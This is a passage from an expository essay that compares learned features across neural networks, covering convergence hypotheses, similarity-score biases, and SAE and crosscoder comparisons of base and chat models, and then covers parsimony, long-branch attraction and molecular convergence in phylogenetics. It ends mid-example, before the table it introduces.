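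This conclusion is well supported only for the first two layers. In the fourth layer, the best mapping had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.49 under the strongest penalty, which leaves the mapping almost no weights. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks' deeper layers really differed or the mapping had trained badly. Even a perfect prediction would not determine the features, because many sets of directions span the same subspace.

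### Do more capable networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much broader idea, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same events, so a good model of either would represent those events.

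Their main score measures whether two networks represent the same inputs as similar. They list each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, and the score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use Wikipedia images and their captions. If the language model places a caption about a lighthouse near one about a harbour, the score is higher when the vision model also places the corresponding images near each other.

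Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions.

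Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of the networks distorts some similarity scores. One common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two networks' activations for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, the linear version is

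$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert},$$

where the norms are square roots of sums of squared entries. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, with $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions each, this comes to about $d/(n+d)$. The study used 1,024 inputs. Pure noise would therefore score about 0.5 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 in 8,192. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers these figures, but wider networks still get higher scores by chance.

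The nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Network depth also distorts these comparisons. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match tends to score higher even if the networks share no features.

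Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images and repeating the analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set zero at the score that shuffled data rarely exceeded. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each score correlated with the language models' ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score.

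The main result of Huh and colleagues therefore still holds, since they used nearest neighbours, but the stronger claim that the overall geometry converges loses most of its support. Even locally, the networks were similar in which inputs were neighbours but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

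Neither version identifies features. Rotating all of a network's activations changes every feature direction but leaves the distances and dot products between inputs unchanged, so these scores stay the same. Even if two networks matched perfectly on which inputs are similar, an SAE could still find the wrong directions in both.

### One reality or overlapping needs?

Critics also dispute what the remaining agreement means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of embeddings share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that the events behind the data are not a representation, so representations cannot converge on them. A defender could reply that the target is a *model* of those events, but would then need to say which model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that observed similarity does not justify inferring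 a single underlying reality, and that a stronger argument would have to examine how networks use their representations in tasks.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that representations agree where systems face overlapping constraints, such as similar data, architectures and goals. They cite light receptors, which evolved independently several times, as a biological example. *Umwelt* is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, and more brain capacity would not give them human vision.

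The two accounts differ most over features that networks do not share. Under the Platonic account, these are mainly errors that better models would correct, whereas under the Umwelt account some are useful specialisations, because a network that classifies dog breeds needs different features from one that finds tumours. Bosch and colleagues also cite systematic differences between humans and artificial networks. Most standard image classifiers rely heavily on texture, for instance, while people rely more on overall shape.

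These differences are good evidence that present networks have not reached a single common representation, but weaker evidence about what much larger networks would do. The Umwelt account is hard to refute, because it allows for some universal features and can explain almost any pattern of agreement by some overlap in constraints. But it gives a good reason not to discard an SAE latent merely because a second network lacks it.

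### Matching SAE latents across language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues directly compared SAE dictionaries from pairs of models, including Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two generations of Gemma, and two versions of Llama. They expected the latents to differ between models but their directions to have a similar arrangement.

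The directions of two models lie in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so their cosine similarity has no meaning. Lan and colleagues instead ran the same text through both models and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose two latents had no word in common among their five most activating tokens, and cases in which several latents had the same partner.

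Lan and colleagues used two measures to compare the arrangements of the paired decoder directions. SVCCA finds weighted sums of coordinates in each model that rise and fall together across the pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. As a control, they randomly shuffled the pairings.

| Comparison | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, random pairs |
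|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, one pair of middle layers | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Pythia models, 228 latents for time | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 latents for countries | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The Gemma result in the first row is far above chance. The result in the last row is not statistically significant, because small groups of latents can look similar by accident. For the middle layers in the first row, RSA gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. The distances between latents therefore agreed much less than the SVCCA score might suggest.

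These scores also cover only a selected part of each dictionary. The filters typically kept about 20 per cent of the pairs, and only 7 per cent for the Llama models, whose SVCCA score was 0.3. Lan and colleagues explain that forcing every latent to have a partner would produce bad matches and lower the scores. Filtering is reasonable if the aim is to find a shared part, but it leaves the rest of the dictionary largely unmeasured.

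Shuffling the pairs shows that the matching clearly matters, but it does not remove the shared causes of agreement. Both SAEs learn from models of similar text, and the filters favour latents that respond to the same words. For example, the 126 "calendar" latents in the Pythia comparison scored 0.65, but Karkada and colleagues' account of the month circle would predict a similar arrangement from word statistics alone.

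Similarity was strongest in the middle layers and not significant in the first. This counts against the simplest version of that explanation, in which word identity alone produces the agreement, because first-layer activations should depend most directly on the current word. Lan and colleagues suggest that the first layer may contain few meaningful features. They do not claim to measure whether the latents are true features.

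### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by fitting one sparse dictionary to both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, according to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). One use is to compare a base language model with the chat model that developers make by training it further on conversations.

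The encoder reads both models' activations and produces a single code $c$. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j c_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j c_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}} .$$

The original version adds an L1 penalty that depends on the lengths of both directions:

$$\mu \sum_j c_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

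If a latent is useful for both models, both of its directions should be long. If only the chat model has the feature, the base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore used the two lengths to classify latents. Minder and colleagues classified a latent as "chat-only" if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

### Features that only look exclusive

The L1 penalty can make this classification wrong in two ways, one of which Minder and colleagues call *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With a squared reconstruction error and $\mu = 0.4$, the penalty reduces each strength by 0.2, as in an ordinary SAE, leaving 0.8 and 0.1. The base direction is then an eighth as long as the chat direction, so the latent counts as chat-only. If the feature's strength in the base model were 0.2 or less,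 its base direction would vanish.

The other failure, *latent decoupling*, can occur even when the feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. Out of 100 texts, it appears in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on 20. An accurate dictionary would use three latents, one for each case. But a dictionary with just two latents, one chat-only and one base-only, also reconstructs everything if both activate on the 60 shared texts.

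| Dictionary | L1 penalty over 100 texts, divided by $\mu$ | Latents active, added up over 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 80 + 80 = 160 | 160 |

The L1 loss is the same for both dictionaries. The two-latent dictionary may have the advantage in practice, because it frees a latent for use elsewhere. On three quarters of the texts where its "chat-only" latent is active, the base model also contains what that latent represents.

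To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits some target in the base model:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_x \lVert \beta\, c_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Dividing the base model's value by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 for a feature exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. If the target $y$ is the part of the base activation that the other latents do not reconstruct, a high ratio indicates shrinkage. If $y$ is the reconstruction itself, a high ratio indicates decoupling. The examples above have ratios of 0.3 for shrinkage and 0.75 for decoupling, which exceed Minder and colleagues' limits of 0.2 and 0.5.

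Among crosscoders trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. L1 crosscoders trained independently by another team had similar problems.

### A limit on active latents instead of a penalty

The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents are active on average. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so training no longer pushes a weak but useful base direction to zero. The limit also breaks the tie in the table in favor of the accurate dictionary, which activates fewer latents. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both tests.

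Minder and colleagues then checked whether the latents accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the output with the chat model's own predictions. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to chat, judged by the lengths of each latent's two directions. Over nine tokens near the start of a response, the more specific half of these latents closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not pick out the more important half. Ranking by latent scaling worked much better, so the L1 crosscoder did contain important chat latents that the ranking by length had missed.

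Some of the BatchTopK latents were for questions about the model's own experiences, false statements by the user and several kinds of request that the model refuses. Adding the latents changed the predictions, which is better evidence than a label alone. The evidence is still incomplete, because over full responses the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it reconstructed.

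BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. Its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they let each model choose its active latents separately, the crosscoder found more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not.

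A crosscoder latent that looks shared can be misleading. If the base model has one feature and the chat model has a different one that occurs on the same texts, a single latent with a long decoder direction for each model can represent both. The two models share the latent's activation by construction, so that activation cannot show whether they represent the same thing. Crosscoders also cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old feature that became active on new texts.

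### What agreement can support

| Comparison | How different are the networks? | What does it compare? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same images and design, different random starts | Units and small groups of units |
| Huh and colleagues; Gröger and colleagues | Different data, designs and purposes | Which inputs are neighbours |
| Lan and colleagues | Related language models, mostly trained on similar text | Directions of SAE latents |
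| Minder and colleagues | A chat model and the base model it came from | Latents of one crosscoder |

The comparison with the most varied networks does not identify directions, and the comparisons that examine sparse latents use closely related networks. A chat model inherits most of its features from its base model, so their agreement does not show that they learned those features independently. The best evidence would be matching dictionaries learned separately from networks with little in common, and none of these comparisons provides it.

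On the available evidence, a latent that matches across two networks may reflect only a regularity in the data. SAEs on untrained networks can produce latents with plausible explanations, and two untrained networks given the same text could easily produce matching latents. It would help to compare how closely latents match between trained networks and between untrained ones, and to train the two networks on different kinds of data.

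Agreement between networks is better evidence that a feature is *useful* if it increases with the networks' ability, as Huh and colleagues found for agreement about which inputs are neighbours. They also describe experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned mapping. The combined network still worked well, even when one network had learned to classify objects and the other scenes, so the later layers could evidently use the information they received. But because the mapping can rotate the whole space, this success does not depend on any particular set of feature directions.

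To show that both networks *use* a direction, researchers have to change it in each network and find corresponding effects. Arditi and colleagues, whom Lan and colleagues cite, did something close to this when they found directions in 13 models that control whether a model refuses harmful requests. This is good evidence of a common mechanism, but the directions came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, not from a sparse dictionary. The equivalent experiment for the latents that Lan and colleagues matched would be to remove both members of a pair and check whether the two models lose the same ability.

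## Phylogenetics: when the simplest tree is the wrong one

Phylogenetics reconstructs how species are related, usually as a tree whose tips are species and whose branching points are their common ancestors. The evidence is shared traits, such as an anatomical feature or the letter at one position (a *site*) in a DNA sequence. Two species can share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because each lineage acquired it separately. Biologists call separate acquisition *convergence*, and they call a shared trait that did not come from a common ancestor a *homoplasy*. A match between two separately trained neural networks also has more than one possible cause.

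*Parsimony* is the rule of choosing the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes, which amounts to assuming as little homoplasy as the data allow. In 1978 the geneticist Joseph Felsenstein proved that this rule can select the wrong tree, and that collecting more data can make that error more likely.

### Counting changes on four species

If we ignore the position of the oldest ancestor, four species can be related in three ways, written AB|CD, AC|BD and AD|BC. In AB|CD, a central branch separates A and B from C and D, and each species has its own outer branch.

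Suppose a trait has two states, 0 and 1, and that A and B have state 1 while C and D have state 0. The tree AB|CD can explain the trait with one change, on its central branch, while either of the other trees needs two. A trait in which only one species differs needs one change on every tree, and a trait in which all four species have the same state needs none, so neither kind helps to choose a tree.

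Parsimony on four species therefore works like a vote among the traits that divide the species two against two. If 60 traits pair A with B, 40 pair A with C and 30 pair A with D, then AB|CD requires 60 + 80 + 60 = 200 changes, AC|BD requires 220 and AD|BC requires 230.

### Two long branches

In *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, Felsenstein (1978) asks which tree wins this vote as the number of traits grows without limit. A method is *statistically consistent* if it reaches the right answer in that limit.

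Suppose the true tree is AB|CD. Each trait has probability $p$ of changing along each of the outer branches to A and C, and a smaller probability $q$ of changing along each of the other three branches. Changes from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 are equally likely. A and C have *long branches*, meaning that traits are more likely to change along them, either because their lineages evolved faster or because more time passed.

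A trait supports the true tree if A matches B, C matches D, and the two pairs differ. If the central branch does not change, this happens when both members of one pair change and neither member of the other does. If the central branch does change, it happens when all four outer branches change or none does. The total probability is

$$P_{AB|CD} = (1-q)\cdot 2pq(1-p)(1-q) + q\left[(1-p)^2(1-q)^2 + p^2q^2\right].$$

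The same reasoning gives the probability that a trait pairs A with C and B with D:

$$P_{AC|BD} = (1-q)\left[p^2(1-q)^2 + (1-p)^2q^2\right] + q\cdot 2pq(1-p)(1-q).$$

Subtracting the first from the second and simplifying gives

$$P_{AC|BD} - P_{AB|CD} = (1-q)(p-q)^2 - q(1-p-q)^2 = (1-2q)\left[p^2 - q(1-q)\right].$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, the wrong tree gets more votes whenever

$$p^2 > q(1-q).$$

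Felsenstein also shows that parsimony never favors the third tree, AD|BC. For small probabilities, parsimony fails roughly when $p^2 > q$, meaning that two coincidental changes on the long branches are more likely than one change on the short central branch.

With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, the average result for 1,000 traits is as follows.

| Pairing that the trait supports | Traits | Due to a single change on the central branch |
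|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D (true) | 68 | 29 |
| A with C, B with D (wrong) | 124 | 0 |
| A with D, B with C (wrong) | 52 | 0 |

Of the 124 traits that pair A with C, 117 changed on both long branches and on no other branch. Only 29 of the 1,000 traits are direct evidence of the ancestry that A and B share.

With 100 traits, the true pairing still has about a one in eight chance of getting at least as many votes as AC|BD. With 1,000 traits, the chance is below one in 10,000. A biologist who sequenced more DNA to resolve doubt would become more confident in the wrong tree.

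Parsimony can fail even when change is rare. When $q$ is 0.01, it fails once $p$ exceeds about 0.1. But slowing all the lineages in proportion helps. Halving both probabilities in the example gives $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, which makes parsimony consistent because $p^2$ (0.04) is less than $q(1-q)$ (0.0475).

Biologists call this error *long-branch attraction*, and they call the range of branch lengths that produces it the *Felsenstein zone*. *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* (2005) points out that "short-branch attraction" would be an equally good name, since B and D also resemble each other, having both kept ancestral states.

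Felsenstein left readers to decide whether the result was a warning about parsimony or whether it required such extreme conditions that it supported the method. He conceded that real traits are rarely independent or governed by the same probabilities. But he thought that not knowing how traits evolve was no reason to favour a method.

### Farris's defence of parsimony

The systematist James Farris replied in 1983 with *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*. He argued that when a trait conflicts with a tree, anyone who defends the tree has to dismiss the trait as a homoplasy, usually for no reason other than the tree itself. If scientists could freely dismiss conflicting evidence this way, no observation could count against a theory, so the best tree is the one that requires the fewest dismissals. Farris also argued that a tree explains a shared trait only if the species inherited it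 from a common ancestor, so the tree with the least homoplasy explains the most.

He denies that minimizing homoplasy assumes that homoplasy is rare. Statisticians fit a line to points by minimizing the scatter around it, without assuming that the scatter is small. In his example, ten traits pair A with B and one pairs B with C. If homoplasy is so common that only one of the eleven traits is genuine, and each is equally likely to be that one, then pairing A with B is correct in ten cases out of eleven. On this argument, more homoplasy weakens the case for the simplest tree but can never make another tree the better choice.

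The argument works only if homoplasy is equally likely to support each pairing. Long branches violate that condition because they concentrate coincidental changes in A and C. In Felsenstein's example, the wrong pairing has the most support, even though all of that support is coincidental.

Farris also objects that Felsenstein's model is unrealistic. Tooth counts, for instance, change more often in fishes than in mammals, so different traits do not share one set of probabilities. Anatomists also do not sample traits at random, and by looking closely they may discover that two similar structures arose separately. Farris compares the possibility that nature matches the model to Descartes's worry that a demon distorts everything we perceive. He thinks we cannot disprove either possibility but should not change methods because of it.

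These are good reasons not to apply Felsenstein's exact inequality to real species, but weaker reasons to dismiss the problem. The error depends mainly on lineages evolving at different rates, which is common. Farris himself suggests that horseshoe crabs have evolved more slowly than insects, and *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* reports that almost all real data sets show such differences, often large ones. Close inspection is also less useful for DNA than for anatomy, because a DNA site has only four possible letters and two separate changes to the same letter look identical.

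### Likelihood and its dependence on a model

The main alternative to parsimony is *maximum likelihood*. Sober, in *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood*, describes it as the search for the tree that gives the observed traits the highest probability. If pattern $i$ has probability $P_i$ under a tree and occurs $n_i$ times, the tree's likelihood is

$$L = \prod_i P_i^{\,n_i}.$$

The method adjusts the branch probabilities to make $L$ as large as possible for each tree, then compares the trees.

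Likelihood can find the right tree in Felsenstein's example because it also uses the traits that parsimony ignores. Out of 1,000 traits, there are 182 in which only A differs from the other species and 182 in which only C does, but just 62 each for B and D. These counts show which branches are long and therefore how many coincidental matches to expect between A and C. Across all traits, A matches C in only 52 per cent, barely more than chance, but matches B in 58 per cent.

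Felsenstein argues that likelihood is consistent for models of this kind, whatever the branch probabilities. But he says the method's weakness is that it needs a believable model, which biologists will hardly ever have. Farris similarly objects that consistency is a relation between a method and a model, so if the model is false, a proof of consistency implies nothing about the tree the method returns.

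According to *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics*, computer simulations have shown that parsimony is the method most sensitive to long-branch attraction, but all the main methods can suffer from it. Larger data sets have not removed the problem. *QuCo* (2022), which introduces a method for estimating gene and species trees together, still describes long-branch attraction as one of the most challenging sources of systematic error in studies of many genes.

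### The Farris zone

Parsimony does better than likelihood in some simulations where the two long branches are neighbours on the true tree, an arrangement known as the *Farris zone*. *Utility of characters evolving at diverse rates of evolution* describes simulations in which the systematist Mark Siddall demonstrated "long-branch repulsion", where likelihood tends to separate long branches that belong together.

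Parsimony succeeds if the true tree is still AB|CD but the long branches lead to A and B instead of A and C. With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, 149 traits in 1,000 support the true tree and 43 support each of the other two trees. But 117 of those 149 traits again come from coincidental changes on the two long branches. Parsimony treats these changes as evidence of shared ancestry, and here they happen to support the right tree.

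If the central branch were removed, all four lineages would start from the same point, and no two species would be closer relatives than any others. Parsimony would still receive 133 votes for AB|CD and 43 for each alternative. *Analysis of long branch extraction and long branch shortening* uses simulations of six-species trees to make the same criticism, that parsimony's bias can look like greater accuracy when the long branches really are neighbours.

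Likelihood treats many matches between long branches as probable coincidences, so it may need more data to group them. If its model is correct, it will still find the right tree with enough data. The Farris zone is therefore a reason to prefer parsimony only if there are already grounds to think that the long branches belong together. *Phylogenomic mixture models outperform homogeneous and partitioned models* (2026) tests methods on two ten-species trees, one from each zone, and multiplies the lengths of their longest branches by factors from 0.1 to 10.

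### A model that makes parsimony a likelihood method

Christopher Tuffley and Mike Steel proved in 1997 that parsimony and likelihood select the same tree under a model with *no common mechanism*. In this model, each trait has its own probability of changing along each branch, so a branch that is long for one trait may be short for another.

For traits with two states, suppose that either starting state is equally likely and that no branch has a change probability above one half. Likelihood can choose the branch probabilities separately for each trait. The best choice is to give a probability of one half to each branch that needs a change, and zero to every other branch. If trait $i$ needs at least $k_i$ changes on a tree, its probability is then $(1/2)^{k_i+1}$, with one factor of one half for the starting state and one for each change. Multiplying over all traits gives

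$$L = \prod_i \left(\tfrac12\right)^{k_i+1}.$$

This is largest for the tree with the fewest changes in total, which is the most parsimonious tree.

The theorem gives parsimony a statistical interpretation, but it does not make parsimony consistent. In Felsenstein's example, a special case of this model in which all traits have the same branch probabilities, parsimony still converges on the wrong tree. More data normally improves a likelihood estimate because each unknown is estimated from more observations, but under this model every new trait on four species adds five unknowns, one for each branch. Felsenstein had raised the same problem with an earlier likelihood argument by Farris, which estimated ancestors' traits along with the tree.

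The model with no common mechanism, which allows every trait its own probabilities, may also be too flexible to describe evolution well. John Huelsenbeck, Michael Alfaro and Marc Suchard reported in 2011 that biologically inspired models strongly outperform it.

### Does consistency matter in practice?

In 2016 the editors of the journal *Cladistics* declared parsimony the journal's "epistemological paradigm", and critics on Twitter called this dogma. Andrew Brower, an entomologist and an editor of the journal, defends parsimony in *Systematics and Parsimony*, a published version of his 2019 lecture. He argues that any method can be inconsistent if the data do not fit its model, and that nobody can tell whether a method is approaching the true tree for real species because nobody knows what that tree is.

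Brower supports this with a comparison of published studies that had analysed the same data with both parsimony and a model-based method. He and a colleague found that in more than 99 per cent of cases, the researchers did not consider any difference in the results worth mentioning. He concludes that if parsimony regularly gives wrong trees, the models must do so too.

The comparison is good evidence that the choice of method often makes little difference, but weaker evidence that the trees are right, because two methods can share an error. The measure is also crude, since it depends on what authors chose to discuss. Even if disagreements are rare, they may occur mostly in data sets with branches of very unequal length, which are the cases in dispute.

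Brower also treats parsimony as a rule for drawing conclusions, not a claim that evolution takes the simplest path. He prefers the most parsimonious tree because it requires the fewest unsupported assumptions, "not because cladists believe it is more likely to be true". This protects parsimony from Felsenstein's result, but it leaves someone who wants to know which species are close relatives without a reason to think that the tree is true.

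His claim that errors cannot be detected is also too strong. Biologists can compare trees from different genes, and this exposed the mistake in the Prestin and snake mitochondria cases below.

### Parsimony without homoplasy

Long branches mislead parsimony by producing homoplasy. *Inconsistency of parsimony under the multispecies coalescent* (Rickert, Fan and Hahn, 2025) shows that parsimony can be inconsistent even when no site changes twice.

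A gene's history can differ from the history of the species carrying it. Suppose A and B are the closest relatives among three species. If we trace one gene back in time, the copies from A and B may not meet in the population ancestral to just those two species. They then enter the older population that was also ancestral to C, where any two of the three copies may meet first. This is called *incomplete lineage sorting*. In the standard model, the *multispecies coalescent*, the copies fail to meet in a population that lasts for time $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, where time is measured in units of $2N$ generations and $N$ is the effective size of the population. For $x = 0.1$, the gene's tree matches the species tree about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the two wrong trees occurs about 30 per cent of the time.

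For three species, the most common gene history always matches the right tree, but with more species it can match a wrong one. Researchers usually join many genes into one long sequence and apply parsimony to it, which combines these conflicting histories. Under a model in which each site changes at most once, Rickert and colleagues prove that parsimony is consistent for five species if the tree is unrooted, meaning it has no marked oldest ancestor. For rooted trees with five or more species, and unrooted trees with six or more, there are always combinations of branch lengths that make it inconsistent. They report that these combinations include many biologically realistic trees. Removing every homoplasy from the data would therefore not make parsimony reliable.

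Random traits can cause a different kind of failure. In *Circumstances in which parsimony but not compatibility will be provably misleading*, Scotland and Steel (2014) consider data in which some traits evolved without homoplasy and the rest are pure noise. Their theorem covers, for example, 100 species with 50 perfect traits, each uniting a different pair of species, and 400 random traits. For any fully branching tree that includes all 50 pairs, the expected number of trees that are more parsimonious and include none of the pairs is at least $10^{100}$.

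This weakens Farris's argument that abundant homoplasy can never count against the simplest tree. The random traits do not favour any particular rival tree, but there are so many possible trees that some will fit the noise better by chance.

Scotland and Steel show that an older method, *compatibility*, almost always finds the perfect traits in this example. It looks for the largest set of traits that all fit one tree without homoplasy, rather than minimizing the total number of changes. Random traits on 100 species almost never fit together, so they do not form large sets. But the example is deliberately extreme, and Felsenstein shows that compatibility can also fail when branch lengths are very unequal.

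### When the simplest tree is nearly right

A wrong tree may differ only slightly from the true one. *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data* (Howard-Snyder, Dumm and colleagues, 2023) studies virus samples so closely related that most differ from another sample by at most one mutation. Such data might seem ideal for parsimony, because the same mutation has little time to happen twice between samples.

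Howard-Snyder and colleagues took sections of a tree of more than 2 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes and simulated evolution along them. They made some sites mutate much faster than others and adjusted the settings so that the simulated data supported about as many different groupings as real data do. The tree that generated the data was rarely the most parsimonious one.

The usual reason was that the same mutation had occurred on two sister branches. Parsimony replaces the two mutations with one on the branch above them, so the tree needs one fewer change. These errors were mostly local, and the true tree often shared many groupings with the most parsimonious trees.

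Parsimony also does not select a single tree in this setting. For 620 distinct virus sequences, Howard-Snyder and colleagues found more than $10^{20}$ trees tied for the fewest changes. They therefore used these trees as a starting point, sampling from them and correcting them by randomly adding the kind of repeated mutation that parsimony removes. On simulated data, this method estimated how much confidence to place in each grouping more accurately than traditional methods did.

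### Prestin in bats and dolphins

In the examples so far, homoplasy arises by chance, but natural selection can also produce it when separate lineages face the same demands. The standard example is Prestin, an inner-ear protein that amplifies sound and matters for the high-frequency hearing that echolocation requires.

Echolocating bats belong to two major groups, one of which also includes fruit bats that do not echolocate. According to *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* (2013), a review of the evolution of bat senses, a tree built from the Prestin protein wrongly groups the echolocating bats together without the fruit bats. *Genome-Wide Screens for Molecular Convergent Evolution in Mammals* (2017) describes how the Prestin tree also groups bats with dolphins, which echolocate but are much more distant relatives.

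The conflict with the accepted species tree was the first sign of an error. Another was that the parts of the protein within the cell membrane supported the species tree, while the parts on either side of the membrane supported the false one. Shared ancestry should affect the whole protein, so a signal confined to certain parts suggested selection on how the protein works.

Geneticists then looked for the same signal in 2,326 proteins. They compared how well each protein's sequences fitted the accepted tree and two false trees, one grouping the echolocating bats together and the other grouping them with the dolphin. Average support across sites favoured the first false tree in 824 proteins and the second in 392. Prestin ranked 43rd for the first and 22nd for the second. At first sight, this suggested that adaptation to echolocation had left traces across the genome.

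These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many proteins would favour a false tree anyway. Thomas and Hahn (2015), in *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data*, point out that molecular convergence also happens by chance. Critics therefore asked for a null model, an estimate of how much convergence to expect without adaptation. One control swaps an echolocating and a non-echolocating group of bats in the false tree, so that the tree unites species that do not share the ability. If as many proteins favour this control tree, the original count is not evidence about echolocation. When critics made such comparisons, the apparent genome-wide excess of convergence disappeared.

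A second null model uses the number of *divergent* sites, where two lineages changed to different amino acids. Without adaptation, the number of convergent sites should be roughly proportional to the number of divergent sites, because lineages that change more also match more often by chance. A later study applied this test to the dolphin and the common ancestor of bats, and hearing genes still showed more convergence than other genes (p = 0.004). The evidence for adaptive convergence is therefore much stronger in hearing genes than across the whole genome.

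Another check is to compare each echolocator with a close relative that can't echolocate. *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis* (2025) pairs a small echolocating bat with a fruit bat, and the bottlenose dolphin with a sheep. It then searches 14,509 proteins for a small set that separates the echolocators from their partners. Similarities due only to ancestry should also appear in the partners, so they do little to separate the two groups. Prestin was among the highest-ranked proteins.

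### Snakes and agamid lizards

Prestin is only one protein, and evidence from many other genes can outweigh it. Convergence between snakes and agamid lizards, a family that includes bearded dragons, affected far more data. *Adaptive molecular convergence* (Castoe, de Koning and Pollock, 2010) describes more than 100 parallel amino-acid changes across all 13 proteins encoded by the mitochondrial genome. A few of these changes were enough to produce the wrong tree, even though thousands of other sites contained evidence for the right one.

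The original study, *Evidence for an ancient adaptive episode of convergent molecular evolution* (Castoe, de Koning and colleagues, 2009), exposed the error by analysing the sources of evidence separately. Anatomy, genes in the cell nucleus and most mitochondrial sites supported one tree. A minority of mitochondrial sites, mainly those where a mutation alters the protein, strongly supported another tree that grouped snakes with agamids. If snakes and agamids really were close relatives, the mutations that leave proteins unchanged should have supported that tree too.

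Castoe and colleagues also estimated that about 44 of the 113 convergent changes had causes other than neutral evolution, which is change without selection. Most of the changes could therefore have been coincidental, even in a case with unusually good evidence of selection.

Castoe, Jiang and colleagues (2008) had found independent evidence of selection on these proteins. *Adaptive Evolution and Functional Redesign of Core Metabolic Proteins in Snakes* describes bursts of adaptive change in snake mitochondria, some of which affected the parts of an enzyme involved in energy production that move protons and deliver electrons. Adaptation is therefore a plausible cause of the convergence, although this evidence does not identify which of the shared changes were adaptive.

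Adding more mitochondrial genes would not have corrected the tree, because all 13 proteins contained some of the misleading changes. The correction came from other evidence, which selection had not affected in the same way.

### One tree that imitates another

In Felsenstein's example, likelihood can recover the true tree because the full set of trait patterns contains enough information. Frederick Matsen and Mike Steel showed that the patterns don't always contain enough. In *Phylogenetic mixtures on a single tree can mimic a tree of another topology* (2007), they prove that two sets of traits can evolve on the same tree, each with its own branch lengths, and together produce exactly the data expected from a tree that branches differently.

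In an invented example, two genes evolved on the tree AB|CD and contribute equal numbers of two-state traits. In gene 2, A has changed so much that its state is random. The table gives the probability of a change on each branch, with the last column rounded.

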